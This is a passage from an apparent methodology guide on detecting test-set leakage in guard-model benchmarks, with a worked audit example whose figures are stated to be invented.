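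A simpler partial solution for public benchmarks is for developers to search their own training data and publish the identifiers of the test examples that overlap with it. Other researchers can then score any model with and without those examples, and the developer doesn't have to release any training text. The researchers still have to trust that the developer's search was thorough.

#### False reassurance

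A weak check creates unwarranted confidence, and this is the drawback that is easiest to overlook. Goehausen and Sousa randomly shuffle the test labels and compare them with their detector's existing predictions. The predictions do no better than chance, which they interpret as evidence that the detector does not benefit from recognising individual examples. But the predictions would do no better than chance against shuffled labels even if the detector had memorised the entire test set, so the check cannot show whether there is leakage.

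Searches for long runs of identical words have a similar weakness, since they can find nothing even when the training data contains a paraphrase of every test prompt. An audit report should therefore state what kinds of copies the search can find. Planting known copies in the training data, as Oblakov and colleagues did, is a good way to establish this, especially if the copies include paraphrases and translations.

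### A minimal audit on 2,000 test prompts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled prompts from several public datasets for training a guard model, and many of the prompts are rewordings of others. The test set is the published test split of one of those datasets, with 800 harmful and 1,200 harmless prompts. All figures in this example are invented.

The developer groups the 100,000 prompts before splitting them. Each group contains an original prompt, its rewordings and translations, and any near-duplicates that a search finds. The developer sets aside a tenth of the groups for choosing the threshold at which the model flags a prompt, and trains the model on the rest. If the developer were also creating the test set, they would build it from whole groups too. Here the test set is fixed, so the developer has to search it for overlap with the 100,000 prompts.

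The search uses several thresholds and counts harmful and harmless test prompts separately. Jaccard similarity is for three-word sequences, and the developer compares single words in prompts too short to contain any:

| Match in the training data | Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, after standardising | 24 (3%) | 12 (1%) |
| Jaccard of at least 0.8 | 80 (10%) | 36 (3%) |
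| Jaccard of at least 0.5 | 136 (17%) | 84 (7%) |
| Jaccard of at least 0.5 and the same label | 120 (15%) | 60 (5%) |
| Jaccard of at least 0.5, or cosine of at least 0.85 | 280 (35%) | 300 (25%) |

At a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.5, 220 test prompts have a match, and for 40 of them every match has the opposite label. The developer reads all 40 and finds that 28 belong to deliberate pairs of harmful and harmless requests and 12 involve labelling mistakes. The developer also reads a random sample of 100 from the other 180 and finds that 90 are versions of the same request as their match.

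Embedding matching flags another 360 test prompts, but only 15 of the 100 that the developer samples are real copies with the same label. The estimated total is 0.90 × 180 + 0.15 × 360 = 216 copied prompts, or about 11% of the test set. Most of the uncertainty comes from the embedding matches, where the true share of copies could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, or 33 to 84 of the 360 prompts.

Next, the developer scores the model on all 2,000 prompts and again on the 1,820 that have no match with the same label at a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. To measure the inflation, the developer also retrains the model on two modified training sets. The first omits the training prompts that caused those matches, and the second also omits the same-label embedding matches. In both, the developer replaces the omitted prompts with others from the same datasets that have the same labels. Training with three random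 seeds on each of the three sets, including the original, takes nine runs.

Finally, the developer tests the original model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a source that contributed nothing to the training data, after searching for overlap there too. The published scores would be:

| Model and test prompts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, all 2,000 | 86.0% | 5.0% |
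| Original model, 1,820 without a same-label match | 84.0% | 5.3% |
| Retrained without the Jaccard matches, all 2,000 | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| Retrained without the Jaccard and embedding matches, all 2,000 | 83.0% | 5.5% |
| Original model, 400 from an unseen source | 71.0% | 9.0% |

Dropping the matched prompts from the test suggests that leakage adds 2.0 points to recall. The estimate is 1.5 points when the developer instead retrains without the copies that share wording, and 3.0 points when the developer removes the embedding matches too. The 3.0-point estimate may be too high, because most embedding matches share only a topic with the test prompt, and removing them deprives the classifier of legitimate training examples on that topic. If recall varies by less than half a point between seeds, even a 1.5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

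The developer should also publish margins of error that account for repetition within the test set. The 95% margin around a recall of 86.0% would be 2.4 points for 800 independent harmful prompts, but 3.0 points if the prompts carry only as much information as 500 independent ones. The margin for the unseen source is about 6 points, still far too small to explain the drop from 86% to 71%.

The developer could then report a recall of 86% on the benchmark, with roughly 1.5 to 3 points of that due to near-duplicates, and 71% on an unseen source. A developer who can't afford to retrain could publish everything else, but would have to say that the amount of inflation from near-duplicates is unknown. An outsider without access to the training data could fill in only the first and last rows of the table, and could not confirm that the source in the last row was unseen.
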